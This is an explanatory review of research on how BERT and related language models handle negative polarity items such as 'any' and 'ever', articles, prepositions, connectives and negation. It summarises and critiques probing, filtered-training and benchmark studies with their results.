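Errors like these were more common with "any" than with "ever". People agreed with the labels on 78.3% of sentences with "any" and 87.3% of those with "ever". Warstadt and colleagues suspect that people sometimes understood "any" in its free-choice sense, as in "Any child can do this", which needs no negative environment.

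BERT scored above 0.9 on conditionals and sentential negation, where people scored 0.52. But BERT, unlike the people, had trained on thousands of sentences whose labels followed one strict rule, so its higher scores don't mean that it knows English better than they do.

It is also unclear whether a model should divide sentences sharply into good and bad. Warstadt and colleagues say that BERT falls short of the categorical knowledge that some linguistic theories attribute to people. But *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes experiments by Lau and colleagues in which people's judgments of acceptability were a matter of degree, unlike their judgments of whether a number is odd or even.

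Faulty labels remain a problem in newer NPI tests. *BLiMPPI* created its English pairs by altering real sentences, and people who checked a sample flagged 30% as lacking the intended contrast. This probably overstates the problem, because two thirds of each language's sample were pairs that models had got most clearly right or wrong. After the developers corrected or removed flawed pairs, all twelve multilingual models scored above 98% on the English set, while a 5-gram model scored 62.3%. The models only had to rank the sentences in each pair, so the scores don't measure whether they could label a single sentence correctly.

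## What BERT's knowledge of negative polarity rests on

There are at least three ways a model could learn that "ever" fits "No scandals have ever caused an outcry" but not "*The scandals have ever caused an outcry". It could learn a list of words that often occur with "ever" and "any", such as "not", "no" and "if". It could learn the scope of each licensor. Or it could learn a general property of meaning that licensors share, such as downward entailment, and accept an NPI wherever it finds that property.

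All three can explain success with familiar licensors, so the informative cases are unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model has read thousands of sentences with "rarely", but none of them contained an NPI. The table shows whether "rarely" should then make the NPI more probable:

| What the model has learned | Guests have rarely complained about anything. | *Guests who rarely drink have ever complained. |
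|---|---|---|
| A list of co-occurring words | no | no |
| Scope, with a list of licensors | no | no |
| A shared property, without scope | yes | yes, wrongly |
| A shared property and scope | yes | no |

Scope doesn't help in the second row because it determines where a licensor works, not which words are licensors. Linguists usually combine scope with a shared property, as in the last row.

BERT's original training text presumably contained many examples of "if" with "any", so the conditionals left out of fine-tuning in the five-method experiment weren't new to the model. Only someone who controls that text can rule out this earlier exposure.

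### Removing a licensor's NPIs from the training text

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) controlled the training text, but they used two-layer LSTMs, not BERT. They trained the models on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on the nine environments that Warstadt and colleagues had used for BERT.

They first trained a linear probe on the model's vector just before the NPI to tell licensing environments, such as "A lady rarely", from similar non-licensing ones, such as "A lady sometimes". The probe was right 97% of the time. They then left one environment at a time out of the probe's training to see whether the model encoded all nine in a similar way.

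The probe might only have detected that the model expected an NPI next. To check this, they deleted every sentence that contained any of 40 NPI expressions and trained new models on the rest. These models had never seen an NPI, but a probe trained on all nine environments still reached 95%.

Finally, they removed the NPIs of one environment at a time. For adverbs, they deleted sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept "Mary rarely ate cookies". The new model passed an item if it gave the NPI a higher probability after "A lady rarely" than after "A lady sometimes". The table gives accuracy in each test:

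| Environment | Probe on unseen environment, full text | Same probe, no NPIs in text | NPI test, full text | NPI test, this environment's NPIs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 93% | 88% | 88% | 81% |
| Conditionals | 81% | 89% | 80% | 65% |
| Determiner negation | 97% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| Sentential negation | 91% | 86% | 82% | 69% |
| "Only" | 94% | 95% | 84% | 74% |
| Quantifiers | 78% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
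| Embedded questions | 93% | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Simple questions | 80% | 78% | 72% | 68% |
| Superlatives | 66% | 57% | 76% | 72% |

A model with only a list of co-occurring words should score about 50% in the last column. The LSTMs did clearly better in every environment and on average kept about three quarters of their lead over chance. Jumelet and colleagues describe the losses as slight, which is fair for embedded questions but not for conditionals, where the LSTMs lost half of their lead. The LSTMs seem to have used both a shared property and particular word combinations.

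To find out whether the LSTMs used this information to predict NPIs, Jumelet and colleagues compared the probe with the model's output weights. The LSTM computes a score for each word v from its vector h, and the probe uses the same vector:

score(v) = d_v · h + b_v
P(licensing environment) = σ(w · h + c)

If w and d_v point in the same direction, any change in h that makes the environment look more like a licensing one also raises the score of v. When all 50,000 words were ranked by the cosine of the angle between w and d_v, the median rank of 11 NPIs was 9 for the probe trained on all environments. The best possible median is about 6. The NPIs ranked much lower for some single environments, with a median of 1,121 for conditionals and 14,124 for simple questions. These rankings are good evidence of a link in most environments, though nobody changed the vectors to confirm it.

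It's less clear that the shared property is downward entailment. Jumelet and colleagues label all nine environments as downward entailing, although the strict definition doesn't cover questions or "only". After training on the other environments, the probe still recognized "only" and embedded questions over 90% of the time, so the property that licensors share in these models must be broader than strict downward entailment. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the models learned anything about valid inferences or some other feature these environments share.

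### Learning from sentences without the construction

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied this filtering method to transformers as well as LSTMs, and to many kinds of grammatical construction. The transformers were better at predicting text, but both generalized equally well to the constructions missing from their training data.

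A model that handles a construction it has never seen must have learned how from other sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used five small left-to-right transformers trained on Wikipedia to look for those sentences. They estimated how much each training sentence contributed to a model's correct choices in BLiMP. They then set aside direct examples of a construction, deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained the model.

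With the full text, the models chose correctly in 82% of the pairs that test NPIs with "only". Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The models' success with "only" therefore depended heavily on sentences that didn't show "only" licensing an NPI. That success was also fragile, because those sentences made up just 2.5% of the text.

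For NPIs in direct questions, the models scored only 31% even with the full text. Dai and colleagues compared whole sentences, so the rarity of questions in Wikipedia may have lowered this score.

If one general property supported all NPI licensing, the same sentences should help a model with several licensors. Dai and colleagues found that different types of subject-verb agreement shared enough influential sentences to form a group of their own, but the three NPI constructions they tested did not. One of these, sentential negation, grouped with sentences like "There are many books", perhaps because negation matters in both sets of pairs.

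### Degrees of negativity in BERT

Bylinina and Tikhonov (2021), in *Transformers in the loop*, tested the smaller BERT and GPT-2 without further training. They masked "any" and compared its probability in different contexts.

They took 3,844 sentences with a negated verb and "any" from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of older books, and removed the negation. BERT gave "any" a higher probability with the negation than without it 97.21% of the time. In 330 sentences with "nobody" or "no one", it preferred the original to a version with "somebody" or "someone" 98.29% of the time.

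A memorized list of words would explain these results just as well as knowledge of a general property. Bylinina and Tikhonov therefore also generated 20,000 sentences, such as "Few girls crossed any roads", for each of twelve contexts. In logic, "no", "few", "fewer than five" and "at most five" create equally downward-entailing environments. But in experiments by Chemla and colleagues, people recognized the entailments of "no" 72% of the time and those of "at most" only 56% of the time. People's judgments of these inferences were also a better predictor than the logical rule of whether they accepted an NPI.

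Bylinina and Tikhonov collected such differences from several earlier experiments and found all of them in BERT and GPT-2. For example, both models usually favored "any" more strongly after "no" than after "few", and after "fewer than five" than after "at most five". They argue that researchers should compare BERT with people's judgments, and that tests based on strict logic can therefore underestimate it.

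That is a reasonable objection to some of BERT's low scores. But a word list could produce a similar order, since "not" probably occurs with "any" far more often than "at most five" does. Bylinina and Tikhonov don't compare the orderings with corpus counts. They also didn't retrain BERT on filtered text, so the LSTM study is still the stronger test of the word-list account.

They also used the models to make a new prediction. For both BERT and GPT-2, "any" became less likely as the number in the sentence grew, so it was less likely in "At least seventy girls crossed any roads" than in "At least five girls crossed any roads". They then asked English speakers to choose between such sentences, and the 656 who passed the control questions also preferred the smaller number. Neither "at least five" nor "at least seventy" is downward entailing, so the logical rule doesn't predict this preference.

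BERT might connect "any" to its licensor through one attention head, a part of a layer that sets how much information each word takes from the others. On average across natural sentences, a head in the sixth layer put particularly high weight on words like "nobody" when processing "any". In selected examples, it did the same with "without", "if", "unable" and the "do" in a question. Since these licensors are so different, the head might reflect a category they share. But Bylinina and Tikhonov call this a preliminary look, and they didn't switch the head off to see whether BERT's predictions changed.

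### Scope or clause boundaries

A model that treats all licensors alike must still track each one's scope, the part of the sentence where it can license a negative polarity item. Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, found signs that LSTMs track this scope. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for such signs in both sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa.

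They divided sentences with "not" into four zones. In "I have a taxi and I'm not taking any bags but Ana will wait", the first zone is "I have a taxi and", which is outside the scope of the negation. The second is "I", the subject of the negated clause, which is inside the scope but in a position where "not" can't license an NPI. The third is "taking any bags", where "not" can license one. The fourth is "but Ana will wait", which is outside the scope.

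One set of probes received the vector of a single word and had to tell whether the sentence contained "not". A second set received the vector of a word near a masked item and had to tell whether the item was originally from the "any" family or the "some" family. Kletz and colleagues then compared words inside and outside the scope of "not", always at the same distance from it. This control matters because words in scope also tend to be closer to "not", and accuracy fell steadily with distance. These are the average advantages of words inside the scope, in percentage points:

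| What the probe predicts | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, smaller | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether "not" is present | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| "Any" or "some" at the blank | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

All four models therefore encode something that follows the boundaries of scope. But the advantage also appeared at the subject, where an NPI isn't acceptable. If the models encoded exactly where "not" licenses NPIs, the advantage should have appeared only at the words after "not".

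"Not" usually has scope over its own clause, so an apparent effect of scope might only show that the models mix more information between words of the same clause. Kletz and colleagues tested this with the larger RoBERTa by replacing "not" with four words that have no scope of this kind. Being in the same clause improved the detection of "often" by 5.5 points, "house" by 4.7, "wrote" by 3.3 and "big" by 1.1. Three of these advantages are larger than the 2.6 points for "not", so the first row of the table can be explained without a special representation of negation scope in RoBERTa.

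The control is less convincing for the second row, because Kletz and colleagues didn't run an equivalent test for "any" and "some". They also didn't run the clause control on BERT. Still, clause boundaries could explain much of BERT's behaviour, including its low probability for "ever" when "no" is inside a relative clause. In ordinary text, clause boundaries and word order are nearly enough to predict where "any" words appear relative to "not". Of 45,157 sentences containing "not" and an "any" word, at most 769 had the "any" word before "not" in the same clause. Nearly all of those that Kletz and colleagues inspected were parsing errors or other uses of "any".

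### How much nearby words explain in newer models

The 2026 studies of these questions used left-to-right models, so their results don't directly apply to BERT. The broadest is *BLiMPPI*, with 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. The twelve multilingual models it tested averaged 94.5% on pairs that a 5-gram model gets right and 87.7% on the others. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and 2.8 points for the largest (27 billion).

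The pairs that the 5-gram model got wrong tended to have a licensor farther from the polarity item. Accuracy fell as this distance grew in every model, though less in larger ones. Smaller models may rely more on local word combinations, or they may have more trouble with long sentences in general.

*BLiMPPI* also includes a more direct test of the word-list account. If a model learns each licensor separately, NPIs with many kinds of licensors should be harder than those that nearly always occur under negation. The study measures this variety with entropy:

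H = −Σ_e p_e log₂ p_e

Here p_e is the share of an NPI's uses in environment e. An NPI that occurs only under negation has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four environments has an entropy of 2. Higher entropy was associated with significantly lower accuracy in only one of the twelve multilingual models, and some models showed the opposite pattern. The study attributes that pattern to the training data, because many high-entropy NPIs are in English and Dutch, which are well represented in that data. The result therefore gives the word-list account little support but doesn't rule it out.

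### Separate routes to the same prediction

If models recognize one property in all licensors, they might process them all with the same components. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested this on Pythia and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They ran a model on a sentence with a licensor ("No student has liked") and on one without ("The student has liked"). They then copied one component's output from one run into the other and measured how the probability of "any" or "ever" changed.

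For comparison, they used filler-gap sentences, in which a word like "who" fills a role later in the sentence. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked". In the smallest Pythia model, the same three attention heads in the middle layers contributed in all seven filler-gap constructions. The eight NPI constructions shared no such set. Conditionals, for instance, depended most on different components than superlatives did.

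Kumon and Yanaka take this as evidence that left-to-right transformers don't use a single mechanism based on monotonicity. This conflicts less with the LSTM results than it seems to, because different heads could detect "no" and "if" and still change the final vector in the same direction, which is all a shared probe requires. Strengthening the three filler-gap heads also improved the model's accuracy on BLiMP's NPI pairs, so some processing overlaps.

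### "Perhaps" and "only": downward entailment against nonveridicality

Downward entailment and nonveridicality make the same predictions for negation, so a test has to use contexts where they differ. "Perhaps Tom bought fruit" is nonveridical, because it doesn't imply that Tom bought any, but it isn't downward entailing. "Only Tom bought fruit" implies that he bought some, so it is veridical. It also counts as downward entailing under a looser definition, because it entails "Only Tom bought apples" if we assume that Tom bought apples.

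With "only" and "perhaps", English "any" follows downward entailment, so "Only Tom bought anything" is acceptable and "*Perhaps Tom bought anything" is not. According to accounts based on nonveridicality, Mandarin "shénme", which means "what" but can also mean "something", should show the opposite pattern and be acceptable with "perhaps" but not with "only".

Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, tested this in twelve left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, GLM and Yi families. For English, the measure compares a sentence with "anything" to the same sentence with "those things":

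effect(c) = [log P(with "anything") − log P(with "those things")] in context c − the same difference in the plain sentence
strength(c) = effect(c) / effect(negation)

A strength of 1 means that a context supports "anything" as much as negation does, and 0 means that it helps no more than the plain "*Tom bought anything". One model failed a check on negation and questions. The averages for the other eleven are:

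| Context | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility ("perhaps") | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Necessity ("surely") | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Evidence ("apparently") | 1.53 | 0.03 |
| "Only" | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| "The first to" | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| "Regret" | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The first three rows show that the models don't apply one rule to both languages. The last three rows give some support for "any", but only three of the eleven models met Tang's criterion for a clear English advantage. The Mandarin prediction is also uncertain in those rows, because a native speaker, who was also an author, accepted most of the supposedly bad sentences, some only with a suitable context.

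Tang also tested whether English licensors share a representation, using a direction in the models' vectors that separated negation, questions and conditionals from contexts that don't license "any". Removing this direction weakened the effect of negation on "any" in all eleven models. In eight, it also weakened the effect of "only", "the first to" and "regret", which were not used to define the direction. These models therefore represent different English licensors partly in the same way, even if separate components detect them.

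It is still unclear whether that common representation has anything to do with entailment. In English text, "any" rarely follows "perhaps" and very often follows "not", so a model could learn the English pattern from word combinations alone, and the Mandarin pattern in the same way. Tang controls for the plausibility of the sentences and for the extra adverb, but not for how often each context occurs with "any" or "shénme" in the training text.

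## Articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other function words

Words such as "no", "if" and "only" matter in the tests of "any" and "ever" because they license those words. Kim and colleagues (2019) tested what function words themselves contribute to a sentence. BERT's scores ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.97. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) cites the study as part of the mixed evidence on whether models know function words. But the lowest scores probably come from classifiers that failed to train, so they are poor evidence that BERT lacks this knowledge.

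### Changing a word and asking people

Kim and colleagues took sentences from existing collections, changed function words in some of them, and had three people judge each result. Four of their nine tasks ask whether a sentence is acceptable:

- *Wh-words.* They replaced "who", "what", "where", "when", "why" or "how" with another of the six, as in "a Mr. Nice Guy like Melcher, what is now 46".
- *Articles.* They swapped every "the" for "a", or the reverse, so that "the case is remarkable for the cooperation" became "a case is remarkable for a cooperation". They used only sentences with several such articles, because changing a single one usually left the sentence acceptable.
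- *Conjunctions.* They replaced "and", "but" or "or" with one of the others.
- *Sentence boundaries.* They removed the punctuation and capitals from two neighbouring sentences, then split the text either in the right place or near it.

They kept an item only if most of the judges gave the expected answer.

In the other five tasks, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "With a single jerk the man's head tore free" implies that the head tore free "from a single jerk", but not "without a single jerk". These tasks cover prepositions, comparatives such as "more", quantifiers such as "all", spatial words such as "left", and negation. The judges' ratings determined the labels for these tasks, so a change that turned out not to affect the meaning did not lead to a wrong label.

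This gave 3,544 examples in total. The scores are proportions correct:

| Task | Examples | Most common label | Best LSTM | BERT | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-words | 584 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Articles | 508 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Conjunctions | 456 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Sentence boundaries | 478 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 358 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
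| Negation | 591 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Comparatives | 89 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Spatial words | 157 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Quantifiers | 323 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested which kind of training teaches a network most about function words. They trained one LSTM design on seven tasks, including language modelling, translation and matching captions to images, then froze each network and trained a small classifier on its output. Language modelling did best on average.

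They added the smaller BERT for comparison but used a different procedure. For the acceptability tasks, they fine-tuned the whole model. For the inference tasks, they used a BERT that Devlin and colleagues had already fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. The gap between BERT and the LSTMs therefore reflects combined differences in design, pretraining and procedure.

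The annotators' scores also need care, because the same three people supplied the labels. When all three agreed, all three counted as right, and when one disagreed, the other two did. If U is the share of items on which they were unanimous, then

annotator accuracy = U + (1 − U) × 2/3

For wh-words, U is 0.587, which gives the score of 0.86 in the table. The score can't fall below 0.67, however much the judges disagree. BERT's 0.97 on conjunctions therefore doesn't show that it understands them better than people do.

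In the table, BERT scores 0.52 on both articles and prepositions. That is close to chance for articles, which have two equally common labels, but well above the 0.37 it would get on prepositions by always giving the most common of three labels. People found the prepositions hard too, and agreed unanimously on only 32% of them.

### Missing knowledge or failed training

BERT did no better than an LSTM with random, untrained weights, which scored 0.51 on wh-words and 0.59 on articles. The LSTM trained as a language model scored 0.67 and 0.72. Fine-tuning probably failed, since it would be strange if BERT, with far more training on text, had learned less about articles than a random network.

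Each acceptability classifier had only about 400 training examples, and fine-tuning BERT on small datasets was known to be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) shows that changing only the random seed can greatly change the result, especially on smaller datasets. According to *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), some seeds produce degenerate models. In its experiments, correcting the optimizer, improving the starting weights of BERT's top layers and training for longer eliminated the degenerate runs.

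*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) helps explain why small datasets cause trouble. It reports tests on samples of 1,000 examples from three datasets, with 25 random seeds for each. Many more runs failed than with the full data, because a smaller dataset normally means fewer training steps. With enough steps, only one run failed across all three datasets. For comparison, three passes through 400 examples in batches of 32 give a model only about 38 updates.

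There is also evidence from Kim and colleagues' own acceptability tasks. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on them, either directly or after training it on one of eleven other tasks. Each figure for RoBERTa is an average of three runs:

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa, directly | RoBERTa, after the most helpful other task |
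|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-words | 50 | 69.9 | 98.3 |
| Articles | 52 | 47.2 | 93.6 |
| Conjunctions | 97 | 47.2 | 79.8 |
| Sentence boundaries | 90 | 84.7 | 98.6 |

Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that some runs never beat chance, mostly when they fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on these very small training sets. The repeated score of 47.2 looks like the average of three such runs. Their scores average each task's metrics, assumed here to be accuracy and F1. F1 combines precision (the share of items given a label that should have it) and recall (the share of items that should have the label and get it). On a balanced set, a classifier that always gives the label on which F1 is calculated scores (0.50 + 0.667)/2 = 0.583. One that always gives the other label scores (0.50 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Two runs of the first kind and one of the second average 0.472, which matches the reported 47.2.

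RoBERTa's poor result on conjunctions in the table probably reflects failed fine-tuning rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge, since the smaller BERT handles them almost perfectly. The gains from training on another task first support this explanation. For wh-words, one of the two most helpful tasks was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. That can hardly teach a model the difference between "who" and "where", so it must have made the later fine-tuning more likely to work.

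Random training failures alone don't easily explain the score of 0.50 on wh-words. Kim and colleagues trained ten classifiers per task, each tested on a different tenth of the data, and averaged the results. If runs failed at random, some of the ten should have succeeded and pulled the average well above 0.50. Nearly all of them must have failed on wh-words, while the same procedure worked on conjunctions with fewer examples. Wh-words and articles may therefore have been harder for BERT to learn from so little data, but a score of 0.50 can't show that it lacked the knowledge.

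This problem doesn't affect the five inference tasks, since BERT's classifier was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. BERT's low score on prepositions is better evidence of a weakness, though that weakness could come from the classifier's training on MNLI rather than from BERT's pretraining.

### Choosing between "the" and "a"

Researchers can test BERT's use of articles without fine-tuning by masking either the article or the word after it and comparing the model's predictions. In *What BERT is not* (2019), the larger BERT completes "A hammer is a ___" with "hammer", "tool" and "weapon", but "A hammer is an ___" with "object", "instrument" and "axe". All of these completions fit the form of the article. Choosing between "a" and "the" is harder, because the choice often depends on what the listener already knows.

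Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, tested how 45 models, including masked ones, choose between "the" and "a". They took recorded conversations between 12 young children and their mothers, found the places where a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun, and had each model choose the article given the earlier conversation.

Their first test asks whether a model combines both articles freely with nouns or ties each noun to one article. If a noun occurs in k places, and the model gives "the" a probability of p_i in place i, the chance that the noun appears with both articles is

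P(both) = 1 − Π p_i − Π (1 − p_i)

They averaged this over all nouns and compared the average with the value expected if articles and nouns combined freely, given how often the nouns occur and how strongly they tend to favour one article. Thirty of the models passed.

The second test measures how often a speaker changes the article when repeating a noun that the other person has just used. One child kept the article, replying "Found a gate" after the mother said "I'll make you a gate"; "the gate" would have been odd there. Adults talking to each other changed the article 21.5% of the time, and the children 22.6%. The smaller RoBERTa changed it 23.9% of the time, and LTG-BERT, a BERT variant trained on 100 million words, 22.5%. These were the only two of the 45 models to pass both tests. Some masked models trained on about 10 million words, roughly what a young child hears, passed the first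 test but changed the article about 43% of the time.

The second test checks only the overall rate, so a model that changed articles at random 21.5% of the time would pass. Both tests are fairly easy to pass, since they require only that a model show no statistically significant difference from the benchmark across 12 children. Still, the difference between 24% and 43% suggests that RoBERTa uses the earlier conversation.

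BERT can also learn articles well from a larger training set. Tayyar Madabushi, Divjak and Milin (2022), in *Abstraction not Memory*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on 150,000 examples, several hundred times as many as Kim and colleagues had. The model had to choose between "the", "a" or "an", and no article, with one sentence of context on each side. For "the", its choices had a Matthews correlation of 0.63 with the original text, compared with 0.55 for the majority choice of four people, though they had no training on the corpus.

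When all four people agreed on an article, BERT's choices for "the" correlated more closely with theirs (0.81) than with the original text (0.74). When only three agreed, BERT's choices correlated less closely with theirs (0.55) than with the text (0.61). Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that BERT has an abstract grasp of articles, because a model that had only memorized the corpus should always match the corpus. But a model that had memorized which article is most common in similar contexts would also match the people's choices whenever a writer made an unusual one.

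German articles allow a different test of memorization, because the same form can have several uses. "Der" is the masculine article for a subject and the feminine article for an indirect object. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied six models, including German versions of BERT. They found changes to a model's parameters that would turn one article into another for a particular gender and case, such as "der" into "die" for subjects. These changes often also affected articles in unrelated genders and cases, and different article replacements involved many of the same parameters.

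Drechsel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. They may be right, but a model that determined gender and case by rule would still need a last step to turn them into a word. Changing that step could make "die" more likely everywhere without showing how the model had determined gender and case.

### "Without", "or" and "all"

A masked model can often fill in a missing preposition with a word that sounds natural. *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (2019) reports from a manual check that multilingual BERT replaced masked function words quite well but failed completely on long content words. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) describes a test with 2,382 missing prepositions from children's books and notes that the nearby words are often enough to predict them. Grammar also narrows the choice. Yang and colleagues found in 186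 languages that function words attach to a narrower range of word classes than content words do.

None of this shows that a model distinguishes the meaning of "with" from that of "without". In *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) tested such differences in the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa and in ALBERT, another relative of BERT, all without fine-tuning. They wrote sentences in which certain completions would be false or odd, and counted how often the models produced those completions. For example, "John was born in Berlin or in ___" shouldn't continue with "Germany", because anyone born in Berlin was born in Germany.

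| | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without": top prediction is wrong | 51% | 21% | 38% |
| "Without": a wrong word in the top ten | 73% | 42% | 66% |
| "Or": top prediction is wrong | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| "Or": a wrong word in the top ten | 87% | 82% | 47% |

The result for "without" fits BERT's trouble with prepositions in the inference task, although it comes from only 123 sentences about animals. BERT seems to predict words that go with the animal and the verb, and to give "without" too little weight. For "or", its mistakes also depended on the place name. It wrongly predicted Texas and California more often than Indiana or Minnesota, perhaps because Texas and California appeared with their capitals more often in its training data. ALBERT's lower figures aren't clearly better, because it tended to predict similar words regardless of the sentence.

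Kalouli and colleagues also compared BERT's top predictions in pairs of sentences that differ in a function word. The predictions were the same in 50% of pairs with "and" and "or", and in 27% of pairs that contrast "all" with "no" or "some". They interpret this overlap as a failure to learn what the words do. That is reasonable for "all" and "no", since "All insects have ___" and "No insect has ___" can't both be true with the same ending. The overlap is weak evidence of a mistake in the other pairs, because many words fit equally well after "and" and "or", and what is true of all insects is also true of some.

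### "However" and "therefore"

Connectives such as "but", "because" and "therefore" show how two statements relate. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, masked one connective in each of 17,476 passages of ordinary text and compared the probabilities of 66 candidates. The larger BERT gave the original word the highest probability 51% of the time and the larger RoBERTa 66%, which is far above chance. However, the scores varied greatly with the kind of relation:

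| Relation | Typical connectives | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | and, also | 74% | 79% |
| Time | after, since | 50% | 71% |
| Contrast with what one expects | but, however | 25% | 51% |
| Result | so, therefore | 24% | 34% |

When BERT was wrong, its top prediction was often "and", which fits almost anywhere. This tendency may partly explain its success on addition. A different connective can also be acceptable in many of these passages, so the scores may underestimate the models.

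To remove such ambiguity, Pandia and colleagues adapted 30 pairs of short texts from a psychology experiment. In one pair, Mr. Brown needs both glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The missing connective should be "therefore" or "so" if he then heads to the optician, and a word like "however" if he heads to the shoe shop. A model passes a pair only if it chooses the right kind of connective both times. Random guessing would pass about 25% of the time.

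The smaller BERT passed none of the pairs, the larger BERT passed 3%, and the larger RoBERTa passed 10%. Only the largest ALBERT, which passed 30%, did better than guessing. The smaller BERT was right on 73% of the "however" texts and 27% of the "therefore" texts. Since these add up to 100% and it never got both texts in a pair right, it must have got exactly one right in each pair by choosing the same kind of connective for both.

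BERT clearly chose the wrong word, but this doesn't prove that it was entirely insensitive to the difference. Changing the shop could have made "however" more probable without making it the top choice, much as an LSTM's weak sensitivity to "ever" didn't show up in its sentence scores. Comparing the probability of the same connective in both texts would test this.

In 2026, *CxMP* extended tests of this kind to prepositions and set phrases. After a sentence in which one person covers another with a coat, the model should assign a higher probability to the statement that the first person provided the coat. Other items test whether "kicked at the ball" leaves open that the kick missed, or which person moved when one "ran into" the other. Scored by pseudo-log-likelihood, the smaller RoBERTa got 0.573 and the larger 0.674, where chance is 0.50. Two left-to-right models, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410m,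 scored 0.537 and 0.544, although both are larger than the smaller RoBERTa. These figures average over nine constructions, so they don't show how well RoBERTa handles any one preposition. GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly.

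## Whether BERT takes "not" into account when completing a sentence

BERT often gives "without" too little weight, and it could treat "not" the same way. Researchers test this by hiding the last word of a sentence such as "A robin is a bird" and checking whether adding "not" changes what BERT predicts. The usual minimal pairs, which contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, can't test this because "A robin is not a bird" is false but grammatical.

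### Robins, birds and trees

Allyson Ettinger ran this test in *What BERT is not*, with nouns from a 1983 psychology experiment by Fischler and colleagues. Each of 18 nouns appears in an affirmative and a negated sentence, and each sentence has two possible endings, which makes 72 items:

- A robin is a bird / tree.
- A robin is not a bird / tree.

BERT passes if it gives the true ending a higher probability than the false one. Both sizes of BERT passed on every affirmative sentence and failed on every negated one. The larger BERT's top five predictions for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

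People's first reaction is similar to BERT's. Fischler and colleagues measured the N400, an electrical brain response that comes about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits expectations. It indicated that people expected "bird" more than "tree" even after "not", although they know which sentence is true. Ettinger chose these items because they separate quick associations from the full meaning of the sentence.

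"Not" could make "bird" less probable and still leave it more probable than "tree", so a score of zero doesn't show that "not" has no effect. People also have little reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so even a very accurate model of English text might give "bird" the higher probability here.

### Facts and their negations

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used many more sentences. They started from LAMA, a collection of facts with one word missing, and added a negation to 42,867 of them, as in "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". They then measured how often a model's top prediction stayed the same:

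| Facts | Number | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, one-to-one (such as capitals) | 937 | 36% | 23% |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 20,006 | 52% | 45% |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 13,096 | 59% | 54% |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 2,996 | 35% | 31% |
| Reworded quiz questions (SQuAD) | 305 | 43% | 42% |
| Places of birth | 2,937 | 11% | 20% |
| Dates of birth | 1,825 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
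| Places of death | 765 | 22% | 13% |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that the models poorly distinguish positive from negated sentences. For example, the larger BERT completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gives "fly" a higher probability after "cannot". It does the same with "Plato" in "Platonism is not named after ___".

But a model that ignored "not" completely would score 100% in every row, whereas BERT's top prediction changed more than half the time in most of the groups. Some changes were sensible, such as "Lexus is not owned by Ferrari", but others had little to do with truth. BERT's predictions for dates of birth were often nonsense after a negation, probably because people rarely write sentences like these. An unchanged prediction isn't always an error, because if BERT's original answer was wrong, the same answer makes the negated sentence true.

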